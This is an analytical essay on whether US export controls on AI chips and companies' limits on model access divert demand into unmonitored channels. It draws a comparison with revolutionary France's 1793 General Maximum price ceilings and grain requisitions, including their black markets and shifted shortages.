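# Do controls on AI chips and models push access into unmonitored channels? The General Maximum as a precedent

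## Controls on AI chips and models, and the question of where blocked demand goes

The United States restricts exports of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep them from China. The companies that build the strongest AI models restrict who may use them. Both kinds of control block sales that would otherwise have happened, but they don't remove buyers' reasons for wanting the chips or models. Some buyers may give up, some may settle for a lawful substitute, and others may get the same chips or models through channels hidden from the government or company that restricted them.

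In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the dominant American AI chip maker, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits. The new requirement led to a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments, and stopped the company from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025), a Reuters summary of a Financial Times investigation published that July, reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China through the black market in the three months after the controls tightened. Reuters could not confirm the report, and Nvidia responded that building data centres with smuggled chips was impractical because it services only authorised products. The most sought-after chip on the black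 market was the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20 and was already barred from China before April, so the report alone does not establish how much of the trade the H20 licence requirement caused.

The General Maximum is an older example of the same problem. This French law of 29 September 1793 capped wages and the prices of essential goods. The revolutionary government also requisitioned grain, forcing farmers to deliver it at the legal price. Some sellers held goods back or sold them in secret, and supplies taken for Paris left the provinces short.

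### What a chip seller, a cloud company and a model company can see

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of these operations. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it does arithmetic and how fast it moves data in and out of its memory. It also has to exchange data quickly with other chips, because developers train large models on thousands of chips wired together.

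Chips differ so much in power that a count of them means little, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases the conversion on how many low-precision (8-bit) operations a chip performs per second. On that scale, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 126 H100e. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data fast, which suits it to running trained models. Because the unit leaves out memory, it understates the H20's value to buyers who want it for that purpose.

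An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on applications for chips. Under a "presumption of denial" it starts from a refusal, while under case-by-case review an applicant has a real chance. The duty to get a licence can follow the chip abroad, to cover resale from one foreign country to another. It can follow the buyer as well. A law firm's note, CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. ("D:5" is the official label for countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.)

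Once a chip has reached its buyer, the seller can see very little about its use. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) mention Nvidia software that can indicate which country a chip is running in. When the memo was written, only Nvidia's newest generation of chips appeared to support the software, and Nvidia cannot use it to switch a chip off.

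A company that rents out computing power from its own data centre is better placed because, as Tang and Tran point out, it already meters use for billing and can in principle cut a customer off in real time. Finding out what the customer is computing is harder and takes more intrusive monitoring, especially when the customer splits one large job across many accounts.

The company that sells access to a model sees the most about how it is used. It keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, on servers it controls, and customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request with a secret key that identifies the account, and the company runs the model and returns the answer. The company can therefore record each request and answer, along with the payment details, the network address, and the volume and timing of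 use. How much it keeps and reads depends on its contracts and privacy rules. A company that publishes the weights for anyone to download can't record any of this when people run their own copies.

Even an API provider can identify accounts more easily than the people using them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to apply the rule, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 returned after the government relaxed the order.

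### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American policy on chips for China has tightened over the whole period, with two reversals along the way.

- On 7 October 2022 BIS issued its first controls on advanced chips as a class, with limits that depended on a chip's technical characteristics. Earlier measures had dealt with chipmaking equipment or with named companies such as Huawei.
- In October 2023 BIS tightened those limits and widened their scope. The new rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November.
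- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme, as the law firm's account in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) relates, and BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026.
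- On 9 April 2025 the government imposed the licence requirement on the H20, and on any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.
- In July 2025 it reversed course on the H20. According to Epoch AI, China then restricted imports of the chip itself.
- On 15 January 2026 BIS opened a conditional route for the H200, a chip that Tang and Tran put at about six times the power of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that no American customer will wait longer as a result, and that shipments to China and Macau stay at or below half of what it ships to customers in the United States.
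- On 19 November 2026 a further rule came into force. It requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere that rent significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, and for chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning resale to a forbidden buyer.

The January 2026 change eased sales to buyers inside China but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Under the rules, a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting a licensed H200 in Shanghai than at its own subsidiary in Singapore. Sales to China also depended on Beijing, which decides what chips enter the country. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese regulators were approving foreign chips selectively, in some cases requiring buyers to purchase a minimum quantity of domestic chips as well.

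### Limits on who may use a model

Model companies mostly set their own restrictions through their terms of service. The oldest kind is a ban by region. Anthropic already excluded companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In September 2025 it extended the ban to ownership, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. The ban now covers any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an excluded region, wherever it operates. Anthropic made the change because, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, firms from those regions had continued to use its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. BIS's headquarters rule for chips addresses the same use of foreign subsidiaries.

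A ban of this sort works only as well as the company knows its customers, and identity checks are an attempt to improve that knowledge. Anthropic introduced them around mid-April 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic rolls out government ID, live selfie KYC verification for Claude* (2026). ("KYC", a banking term, stands for "know your customer".) An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and other safety or compliance measures as reasons for asking users to verify their identity, so many users may never be asked.

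Some companies have gone further and limited their strongest models to approved users. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely but restricted Mythos 5, the more advanced version behind it, to a small group of users because of cybersecurity fears, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default. Companies' own limits were fairly distinct from the state's export controls until 2026, but the two have become harder to tell apart.

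### What the controls are for

Whether a control works when some demand escapes it depends on its purpose, and the people who write controls have had at least three purposes.

The first is denial of capability. BIS said the 2023 rule was needed to restrict China's access to technology for modernising its military. NVIDIA (2025) reported in a securities filing that the government required a licence for the H20 because the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. A passage of the November 2026 rule, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), names the training of advanced models by companies from "countries of concern". Anthropic's ownership ban partly belongs here, because one of the company's worries is that Chinese rivals will improve their own models by training them on Claude's answers.

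Preventing misuse is a different aim. The restriction on Mythos 5 was about what a user might do with it, such as breaking into computer systems, and a dangerous user could live anywhere. Another aim is visibility, or keeping use where somebody can watch it. Anthropic opens its page on identity checks by saying that responsibility starts with "knowing who is using it". Visibility is also a strong element of the H200 policy, which requires an applicant to give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, and the buyer to screen out unauthorised ones.

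A rule can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule stops the sale of 100 chips to buyers whom BIS could identify, and smugglers then bring in 30 chips of the same type. The rule has mostly succeeded at denial, because buyers have 70 fewer chips, but it has failed to keep use visible, because BIS does not know who has the 30 smuggled chips. The effect on misuse depends more on who bought those chips than on how many there are, and smugglers have no particular reason to vet their buyers.

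Official statements often don't rank these aims. Tang and Tran complain that the H200 decision left it unclear whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions in which it develops. The November 2026 rule has a clearer purpose, which is to repair earlier controls. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, so the agency assumes that blocked demand can move.

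### The argument from the French case

The case for treating the General Maximum as a guide to all this has four steps.

1. A control that forbids a sale, or forbids it at the price buyers would pay, leaves the demand in place.
2. In France that demand drew goods into hidden channels, routes of supply that conceal the goods, the buyer or the use from the authorities. Requisition, meanwhile, relieved a favoured city by moving its shortage somewhere else.
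3. Controls on AI chips and models resemble the French measures in the respects that produced those results: buyers still want the goods, and there is money in supplying them.
4. Tighter AI controls will therefore push access out of open channels, the lawful or authorised routes that a government or company can in principle see, and into hidden ones. They will shift scarcity from one group to another more than they reduce total use.

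Some policy analysts support part of the fourth step without relying on the 1793 precedent. Tang and Tran suggest that if rented computing power becomes harder to get while some chips remain obtainable, firms that would have rented may try to buy hardware instead, which could increase demand for smuggling. They also allow for the reverse, in which demand for American cloud services could fall if H200s become easy to buy in China.

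## Price ceilings in France, 1793–94: goods withheld and goods sold in secret

The National Convention, the elected assembly that governed revolutionary France, put a ceiling on grain prices in May 1793, replaced it in September, extended ceilings to most everyday goods later that month, and rewrote the price formula in November. Each version gave sellers somewhat different reasons to withhold goods or hide them. Several clauses also record what the deputies believed sellers were already doing, which is useful because people who trade in secret leave few records.

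### The laws

By the spring of 1793 France was at war, the British navy was blocking its sea trade, and the government was paying its bills in assignats, paper notes first issued against land confiscated from the Church. The notes lost value as the government printed more of them. On 1 May a delegation from Versailles told the Convention that mothers queued outside bakers' shops from four until ten in the morning for a ten-pound loaf. *Le Maximum et son application dans un district de la Haute-Garonne* (Donat, 1919–22), a study of the district around Beaumont, a market town north-west of Toulouse, reports the petition and sets out the price laws article by article.

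The decree of 4 May 1793 covered only grain and flour. Each department (the main unit of local government) took its average market price between 1 January and 1 May as the ceiling. The ceiling then fell by a tenth on 1 June, by a twentieth of what remained on 1 July, by another twentieth on 1 August and by a fortieth on 1 September, which left it at about 79 per cent of its starting level. The idea of a falling ceiling came from a deputy named Philippeaux, who reasoned that farmers would hurry to sell if they knew they would get less the next month. Anyone holding grain had to declare it, officials could search houses to check, and grain could be sold only in public markets. A buyer and seller who broke the ceiling were jointly liable for a fine of 300 to 1,000 livres, and an informer earned 1,000 livres. Anyone who maliciously spoiled or buried grain faced death.

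According to Henry Bourne's *Maximum Prices in France* (1917), this first attempt had clearly failed by late August, and opinion in the Convention was turning against price ceilings altogether. Then the Paris city council marched to the Convention to demand tougher measures. The law of 11 September set a single national price for grain, at 14 livres for a quintal (about 49 kg) of the best wheat, plus an allowance for transport. It also expanded the rewards for informing by letting a carter who reported his own illegal load keep the horses, the cart and the grain.

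The General Maximum followed on 29 September. The National Convention's *The Maximum* (1793) lists the goods it covered, among them meat, butter, wine, firewood, candles, sugar, soap, cloth, shoes and iron. The law capped their prices at a third above the local price of 1790, and wages at half above the 1790 rate. Shopkeepers had to display a list of their maximum prices. A buyer and seller who exceeded the limit owed the informer a fine of twice the goods' value, and officials added both to the list of suspected persons. A buyer who denounced the seller escaped the penalty.

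The Convention revised the price formula on 1 November. Barrère de Vieuzac's *Loi supplémentaire, présentée par Barrère au nom du comité de salut public* contains the decree and the speech that introduced it. Barrère spoke for the Committee of Public Safety, the small executive that ran the war and the Terror. The new formula took the 1790 price at the place of production, raised it by a third, then added carriage by distance, 5 per cent for the wholesaler and 10 per cent for the retailer. The September law had not allowed merchants a set profit.

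Beaumont's price table shows how the formula applied to the best sugar, which came from Bordeaux. The 1790 price there plus a third was 153 livres, 6 sous and 8 deniers a quintal, which implies a 1790 price of 115 livres. (A livre was 20 sous and a sou 12 deniers.) With carriage and the two margins added, a Beaumont shopkeeper could charge 1 livre, 11 sous and 2 deniers for a local pound, which was lighter than the pound used for the Bordeaux price.

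Another article of the November decree promised compensation to merchants and manufacturers who could prove that the maximum had wiped out their fortune or reduced it below 10,000 livres. A further article said that the authorities would treat as suspects any makers and wholesalers who had stopped producing or trading since the maximum, or who did so in future. So within five weeks of the General Maximum, the lawmakers behind it expected some honest traders to go bankrupt and others to stop doing business.

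The ceilings stayed in force after Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member, was overthrown on 27 July 1794, but enforcement slackened. In November 1794 the Convention raised the grain ceiling to the local 1790 price plus two-thirds. On 24 December it abolished all price ceilings, cancelled pending prosecutions and ordered the release of people jailed for violating the ceilings.

### Why a seller would hold goods back

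Farmers had reason to complain about the Maximum even if everybody obeyed it. In December 1794 Beaumont applied the new rule, which set the ceiling at the 1790 price plus two-thirds, and arrived at 22 livres 5 sous for a quintal of wheat. This implies that wheat there had cost about 13 livres 7 sous in 1790. The national ceiling of 14 livres, in force since September 1793, was therefore only about 5 per cent above the local 1790 price. The law meanwhile let ironmongers and shoemakers charge farmers a third more than in 1790, and let farm labourers ask for half as much again.

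Shopkeepers who sold at the legal price had trouble restocking. In an example with invented numbers, a grocer has 100 pounds of soap. Soap cost 12 sous a pound in 1790, so the ceiling is 16, but the assignat has since lost value and his supplier illegally charges 20. If the grocer sells all his soap at the ceiling, he takes in 1,600 sous, which buys 80 pounds. If he sells those at the ceiling too, he can buy only 64. Each time he restocks, he has a fifth less soap, even before paying rent.

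In principle, the squeeze goes away if every supplier in the chain also obeys the law, but the Convention could not control what foreign merchants charged. Donat reports that in the debate on repeal, a deputy named Richaud said importers often had to resell at a loss because of the exchange rate and would stop importing while the maximum lasted.

A grocer who doesn't want to sell soap at the ceiling price can store it in the cellar until the law changes, which is attractive when soap keeps and paper money is losing value. A producer can make less, or switch to something the ceiling doesn't cover. Richaud argued that farmers would neglect wheat for more profitable crops, or feed it to poultry and other animals whose prices were not capped.

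A seller can also charge the full legal price for something worse. Officials in the district of Le Mans evidently expected this, because their price table specified that milk, at 3 sous a pint, had to have no water in it. Beaumont's table listed several grades of one light woollen cloth and noted that there were fifteen lower grades, each cheaper than the last. An inspector would have needed to know a great deal about cloth to catch a draper selling the ninth grade as the eighth.

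The grocer can also sell secretly, say at 26 sous a pound, 10 more than the ceiling. The fine is double the value of the goods, or 52 sous a pound. Counting only money, selling secretly is more profitable than selling at the ceiling if informers catch fewer than about one sale in five. But the grocer also has to weigh the risk of being listed as a suspect, which in 1793 could mean prison and possibly the guillotine.

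The customer was best placed to inform on a seller, and could collect the fine and escape punishment by doing so. A stranger had strong reason to inform, but a regular customer would gain 52 sous and lose her supply of soap. A seller who dealt only with people he knew was therefore much safer than the size of the reward suggests.

### Butter and grain

Bourne found that the secret trade in butter, eggs and meat became enormous. Small dealers, mostly women, carried small quantities into alleys, to apartment doors and to the service entrances of the rich. He wrote that controlling their prices was "practically impossible" and that the law was "ruinous only to honest butchers and grocers", who had fixed addresses and price lists on the wall.

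Grain was different because officials could commandeer it. It came in bulk from farms whose harvests neighbours could estimate by sight, and it had to travel by cart and pass through a mill before anyone could bake with it. The laws of May and September 1793 required declarations at the farm, permits for transport and sale in public markets. They also barred millers from dealing in grain, on pain of ten years in irons. For butter and meat, the law of 29 September relied on posted prices and informers.

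The legal prices give some idea of the difference. Winter butter was 15 sous a pound at Le Mans, while the national ceiling for wheat was just under 3 sous a pound. A pedlar with ten pounds of butter in a basket was carrying as much value as a man with more than fifty pounds of wheat on his back, and she was much less conspicuous.

Ease of concealment probably explains much of why some goods were sold secretly and others openly, but butter and grain also differ in how long they last. Grain keeps for months, so a farmer who disliked the price could wait. Fresh meat and butter spoil, so their owners had to sell soon, legally or not. Some of the contrast Bourne describes may therefore be between goods that people withheld and goods that they sold in secret, and both kinds were missing from the shops.

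Richaud's speech gives Bourne some contemporary support. He told the Convention that people in Paris would rather pay three or four times as much for goods than wait whole days and nights outside butchers' and other shops for their small ration. He was arguing for repeal and had good reason to pick a striking figure, but his listeners lived in Paris and could judge the claim for themselves.

### Testing this in one district

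Donat's study of Beaumont is a useful check on whether grain was easy to control, because he worked from district and department records rather than Parisian speeches. In the early months, those records show officials failing to control it. On 17 May 1793 the department ordered its municipalities to apply the new grain law. On 9 June its chief legal officer complained that the order had had no effect in a great many of them, and told them all to set a provisional price straight away. The law had failed there because the villages' own officials had not carried it out, not because the villages were hiding anything.

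The problem persisted a year later. In late May 1794 the department blamed anxiety over food mainly on people not carrying out the laws and its own orders, and said that consumption had exceeded the official ration. It told municipalities to monitor the distribution of meat, milk and other foods so that everyone could buy what they needed at the legal price. I think this limits Bourne's contrast, because although grain was easier to find than butter, someone local still had to look for it.

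The new price system also arrived late in this district. The Convention adopted the November formula on 1 November 1793, but Beaumont's printed table is dated 18 May 1794, more than six months later, when the ceilings had only about seven months left to run. This delay contradicts accounts that treat the General Maximum as a single policy in force everywhere from September 1793.

Donat concludes that the laws failed to prevent speculation, hoarding and concealed sales, but he does not describe a single concealed sale. This is only weak evidence against Bourne, since a sale that nobody noticed would not be in the archive. Beaumont therefore confirms weak enforcement but leaves the size of the secret trade open.

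### Accusation and evidence

Much of what people wrote at the time about withholding goods was accusation. In his speech of 1 November, Barrère said that commerce had tried to starve liberty, and he blamed the British government for stirring up the merchants. He also claimed that rich buyers and aristocrats had rushed to buy at the low legal prices, or to empty the shops out of malice, so that the goods had only moved from one storeroom to another.

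The part about emptied shops is more believable than the part about malice, which deserves little weight. Shops could be expected to empty when a law suddenly cut prices, and the deputy Barbaroux, an opponent of the ceilings, had warned in April 1793 that consumers would stockpile grain in their lofts if its price was too low. If both men were right, some of the missing goods were in the homes of people who had bought them legally.

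Accusations of hoarding also predate the ceilings, so the accusations made afterward can't show what the ceilings did. Philippeaux was already blaming hoarders for high prices in April 1793, when he argued for the first ceiling. *Bryan Cutsinger and Louis Rouanet on the Politics and Dynamics of Hyperinflation*, a Macro Musings podcast interview with two economists, describes how some revolutionaries similarly blamed the falling assignat on greedy farmers hoarding food and greedy bankers hoarding gold.

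Better evidence comes from people with no obvious reason to invent it, or from actions against the government's own interest. The complaint of June 1793, in which officials admitted their own failure, and the compensation clause are both evidence of this kind. The release of prisoners in December 1794 shows that courts had convicted people of breaking the ceilings, but not how many.

The prices that deputies quoted in the repeal debate fall somewhere in between. One deputy, Pelet, said he now paid 10 livres for a day's labour that had cost him 20 sous in 1789. If the 1790 rate was the same, the General Maximum would have allowed 30 sous. Pelet was therefore telling the Convention that he paid more than six times the legal wage of the year before, so he can hardly have thought it was much of a secret. But he was speaking five months after Robespierre's fall, and his figure is weak evidence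 of what people paid in the winter of 1793, when breaking the ceiling was far more dangerous.

Enforcement also seems to have varied by place. Rouanet told Macro Musings that, judging from police reports, the threat of punishment for refusing assignats was fairly effective in Paris, where the revolutionaries had good political control, but its effect in the countryside was much less clear. He was discussing paper money, not price ceilings, but the same authorities enforced both.

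### What historians blame

Some writers blame the ceilings for the shortages. In *Do Price Controls Work?*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Miller (2022) argues that governments in revolutionary France, Zimbabwe and Venezuela printed money and then capped prices, which emptied the shops and pushed trade into black markets. His logic is sound and his evidence on Zimbabwe is fairly detailed, but he offers much less on France. He reports that shortages arose after the grain ceiling and that people came to blame price controls for their persistence.

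But the shortages began before any national price ceiling existed. The women of Versailles were already queuing for bread when they went to the Convention to ask for a ceiling. Aftalion's *The French Revolution*, an economic history that is also critical of price controls, gives the same order of events. It attributes the food crisis to a "catastrophic economic policy" and says the crisis led patriots to call for a return to the old monarchy's price controls.

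Other economists focus on monetary policy. Sargent and Velde (1995), in *Macroeconomic Features of the French Revolution*, trace how the state's need for revenue led it to try a series of monetary experiments that ended in hyperinflation. QuantEcon's *Inflation During French Revolution*, an online lecture based on their work, interprets the Terror's monetary policy as a set of legal restrictions meant to keep up demand for the assignat. On this reading, the price ceilings and the ban on trading in gold both supported the currency by force for a while, and the pressure on prices came from printing money.

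War and local unrest also disrupted the food supply, and both could do so without a price ceiling. Donat mentions the farm workers who had left for the army, and Barbaroux in 1793 pointed to ruined roads and a shortage of draught animals. Crowds stopped grain convoys to keep food from leaving their area, so one town could go short while the next had grain.

The ceilings may also have done what the government wanted. In *Foutu maximum*, Rouanet (2022) argues that their purpose was to pay for the war while keeping the support of townspeople, who gained from cheap farm produce that farmers had to sell. He estimates that in their last six months the ceilings saved the government, in real terms, about 40 per cent of its annual budget for 1790. The government could save money only on goods it obtained, so withholding must have been far from total, and a great deal must have been sold at or near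 the legal price, at least when the state was the buyer and could use force.

Bourne likewise doubted that the grain maximum was a complete failure, despite what he wrote about its first months. *Ventres creux contre ventres dorés*, a popular history sympathetic to the Paris poor, goes further, claiming that basic goods were affordable during the Terror and that forced deliveries kept the city adequately supplied until the Convention freed prices. I think this is too favorable. Richaud told the Convention that in many departments people had been living on bread made from oats and other poor grain, and not getting enough even of that. The hunger after repeal doesn't settle the question either. That winter was so cold that the Seine froze between Rouen and Paris, and imported grain rotted in the ports or was looted on the road, so nobody can say how much of the hunger was due to the end of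 the ceilings.

I doubt that anyone can calculate how much of the scarcity the ceilings caused. They more clearly explain the secret trade in butter and meat, since a pedlar selling butter at 26 sous would have had little reason to hide the price without a legal maximum. Hidden grain is harder to interpret, because a farmer with wheat under the floorboards might have been avoiding the legal price, payment in paper money, or requisition.

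## Seizures of grain and the shortages they moved to the provinces

A price ceiling alone left farmers free not to sell. Under requisition, officials set how much grain each farmer had to deliver at the legal price, where, and by what date. Paris and the armies had priority, and some of their grain came from places that were already short.

### How a quota reached the farm

Compulsory delivery began before the national price ceilings. In the autumn of 1792 the department of Seine-et-Oise, which surrounded Paris, ordered farmers to bring three setiers of grain (a setier of wheat weighed about 130 kg) to market for every plough they owned. This did little for local markets because farmers could choose where to deliver and Paris paid more, according to *Riots and Revolution*, a study of the department's food riots (Sanyal, 1994).

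A year later the system was national and much stricter. The law of 11 September 1793 put the interior minister in charge of moving grain from departments with a surplus to those without one. Only the Convention's representatives on mission, deputies with wide powers outside Paris, could requisition for the armies. A central Subsistence Commission began supervising the system in late October. A decree of 15 November allowed officials, in principle, to take a farmer's whole harvest except what he needed to live on.

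The November decree, printed in Archives parlementaires' *Décret concernant l’approvisionnement des marchés et des magasins militaires* (1911), also forbade any town or citizen to hold up grain requisitioned for the armies, Paris or the markets, even if they said they did not have enough for themselves. It promised that the Commission would later replace what each place had given up, in proportion to its needs. The deputies could promise this because they assumed that France had plenty of grain. According to the preamble, an ordinary harvest exceeded consumption by a fifth, and the latest one was very abundant.

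Two days later, Laurent and Isoré, two representatives with the Army of the North, ordered five northern departments to supply 900,000 quintals of wheat, about 44,000 tonnes (*Arrêté pris par les représentants Laurent et Isoré*, printed in 1911). Pas-de-Calais owed 300,000 quintals, the Somme and the Aisne 185,000 each, the Oise 130,000 and the Nord 100,000. Each department divided its share among its districts, and each district divided its own among individual farmers, who could object only if they needed the grain for their own households. The farmers had three months to deliver, with a ninth due every ten days. District treasuries were to pay at once, at the legal maximum price.

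Besides wheat, the order demanded 900,000 quintals of oats or barley and 2.6 million of hay, and it let districts conscript threshers, millers, and farmers with carts. Farmers still had to meet any earlier army requisitions they had not filled, and Laurent and Isoré warned the Convention that this requirement might bring petitions.

### The revolutionary armies

The revolutionaries raised special forces inside France to make farmers comply. *The Terror on the move* (Wheatcroft 1987), a review of the English translation of Richard Cobb's classic study *The People's Armies*, dates the first of these forces to Paris in September 1793, with others following in the departments. Their job was to suppress counter-revolution, and in particular to keep grain moving to Paris at the legal price. Many of the men were urban craftsmen, and their officers included glaziers, clockmakers and engravers. They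 also did plenty of work unrelated to grain. For example, a large detachment of the Paris army went to Le Havre to break a strike in the naval dockyards.

The forces were small and did not last long. The government abolished the departmental armies in December 1793, and the Convention disbanded the Paris army on 27 March 1794. Barrère de Vieuzac's *Rapport, présenté par Barère au nom du comité de salut public* (printed in 1968) put the Paris army at 6,000 men on paper and 4,000 in reality. Barrère credited it with protecting food convoys for a long time, but said it had also briefly harmed the city's supply. He was justifying its abolition just after its commander's execution, so he may have overstated the harm. His figure of 4,000 men is more useful, because a force that size could frighten a town but could not guard barns across France. Requisition continued for months after the soldiers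 had gone.

One of the departmental armies operated around Toulouse, some 600 km south of Paris. *L'Armee revolutionnaire de la Haute-Garonne* (Gerard, 1989) describes a force of 700 men that lasted two months. Its largest expedition began with a quarrel in October 1793 between peasants and buyers from Toulouse at the market of Grenade, a town of about 4,000 people. On 5 November, 173 officers and men marched into the town with two cannon. Most of the infantry came from Beaumont, the town at the centre of Donat's study.

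The expedition's first purpose was to secure grain for Toulouse, but its orders also covered army supplies and the punishment of suspects. Officials could find only 21 aristocrats and suspects in Grenade, so they billeted soldiers on shopkeepers, artisans and innkeepers as well. The search party took 56 sheets, 14 dozen napkins and an English carriage from one house. A nearby farmer who heard about this had a reason to hide his grain even if he thought the legal price was fair.

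### When taking grain only moves the shortage

Suppose two regions each harvest 80 units of grain and need 100. Each is short by 20, for a total shortage of 40. Officials take 15 units from the second region and give them to the first. The first is now short by 5 and the second by 35, so the total is still 40. This is a moved shortage, where scarcity is relieved for a favoured group by taking supply from another, without increasing the total supply.

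If the second region had instead harvested 120, it could have given up 15 and still had 105, and the total shortage would have fallen from 20 to 5. Requisition therefore moves a shortage only to the extent that it takes grain people need. This is why the deputies' claim that France had a surplus mattered.

Seizures can also increase the total shortage. In the example of two regions that each harvest 80, growers in the second might expect officials to return the next year and so sow less. If they harvest only 70 and officials take 15 again, that region is short by 45 and the total shortage rises to 50.

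The effect of hiding grain is less certain. If growers bury 10 of the 65 units they have left, an official visiting the market will think the region is short by 45. If they quietly eat the hidden grain or sell it to hungry neighbours, the real shortage is still 35. If it rots, the real shortage is 45. The Jacobins of Toulouse accused rich landowners of hiding grain, letting it rot and carrying it elsewhere, each of which would do different damage in this example.

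The evidence that people hid goods is better than the evidence that farmers sowed less. In Eschassériaux's *Rapport d’Eschasseriaux ainé, au nom du comité de Salut public* (printed in 2000), the Committee of Public Safety conceded in October 1794 that extreme measures had often led people to hide goods. Richaud's warning that farmers would neglect wheat was only a prediction.

### Hunger next door to Paris

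A grain census completed in December 1793 found that the harvest in the district of Versailles would feed its people for six months. That was an average harvest, so the district normally depended on its neighbours for about half its grain. Those neighbours now also had to supply the armies and Paris.

Sanyal reports that on 21 January 1794 the Versailles market had 55 setiers of wheat for more than 2,000 buyers, or roughly seven pounds each. In February officials wrote that 1,000 to 1,200 people were leaving the market without grain, and soon there was none to sell. Some buyers came from the neighbouring district of Saint-Germain, where conditions were worse.

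The Subsistence Commission had by then granted Versailles 10,000 quintals, to come from six nearby districts. Relieving a shortage in one place meant requisitioning from the places around it. The districts resisted, and on 25 March the public granary held 50 sacks of flour, a third of what the city needed for the next day. In May an attempt to collect grain in the district of Montfort set off a rebellion in two villages, and the commissioners barely escaped alive. On 20 June Versailles cut the bread ration to a pound a day for anyone over eight and half a pound for younger children, and rice made up some of the difference.

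Much of the grain that officials ordered never arrived. By mid-September 1794 the district of Dourdan, one of the more productive in the department, was 12,000 quintals behind on its deliveries to Versailles and 18,000 behind on those to the army. The Army of the North may likewise have received much less than the 900,000 quintals that officials demanded for it.

Mantes, north-west of Versailles, is a clearer case of grain leaving a hungry district. It was pleading for help by February 1794. Several of its municipalities then limited each person to buying less than five pounds of grain a week, and officials worried that farm workers could not do heavy labour on so little. Two-thirds of the district's growers had nothing left, but agents of the Subsistence Commission still diverted grain from the barns to Paris.

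On 6 March the district wrote about its situation to Isoré, one of the two representatives behind the northern requisition, who was by then in charge of supplying Paris. Five days later he told the Convention that eighteen districts had just put a million quintals of wheat at the city's disposal, some of it already milled (*Annonce du représentant Isoré que 18 districts viennent d'approvisionner Paris de blé*, printed in 1965). For a population of about 600,000, that would be a pound a day each for more than five months. Isoré added that he had removed districts without a surplus from the list. He did not name the eighteen, so Mantes may have been one of those he spared. But he was trying to calm fears of famine in Paris, and his assurance is hard to reconcile with the presence of agents in the barns of Mantes.

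Hippolyte Taine, a nineteenth-century historian who detested the Jacobins, collected many complaints like those from Mantes in letters from desperate local officials. Even if the letters are genuine, they may give a skewed picture, because officials asking for relief had reason to exaggerate and Taine had reason to choose the worst letters. The market counts from Versailles are more reliable, although the same officials compiled them.

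### How much of the shortage did seizure cause?

If the Versailles census was right, bad harvests explain little of the hunger in Seine-et-Oise in early 1794. Seizures don't explain all of it either, because the department had shortages before anyone forced it to send grain to Paris. The 1792 harvest was excellent, yet that September the town of Houdan complained that its market was getting only 150 to 200 setiers a week, down from 500 to 600. Sanyal attributes the department's shortages that year to the war and to shipments to Paris and the south. The army needed food, and Parisians could pay more for grain than people in Houdan could.

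The first grain ceiling increased the incentive to send grain to Paris. In May 1793 each department set its own maximum price. Seine-et-Oise fixed flour at 56 livres for a 325-pound sack, while Paris allowed about 69 livres for a slightly smaller one. Flour left for the capital without soldiers having to seize it, because sellers could legally charge more there.

Local authorities then stopped grain from leaving their areas, which can move a shortage elsewhere just as requisition can, but without an army. On 27 May the district of Pontoise banned sales of grain and flour outside the district, and on 1 June the department extended the ban to its whole territory. Crowds stopped wagons on the roads, often with local officials' tacit approval. The administrators of Paris called the ban a project "to starve Paris", but Saint-Germain, which was in the same department as Pontoise and depended on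 its grain, had also protested.

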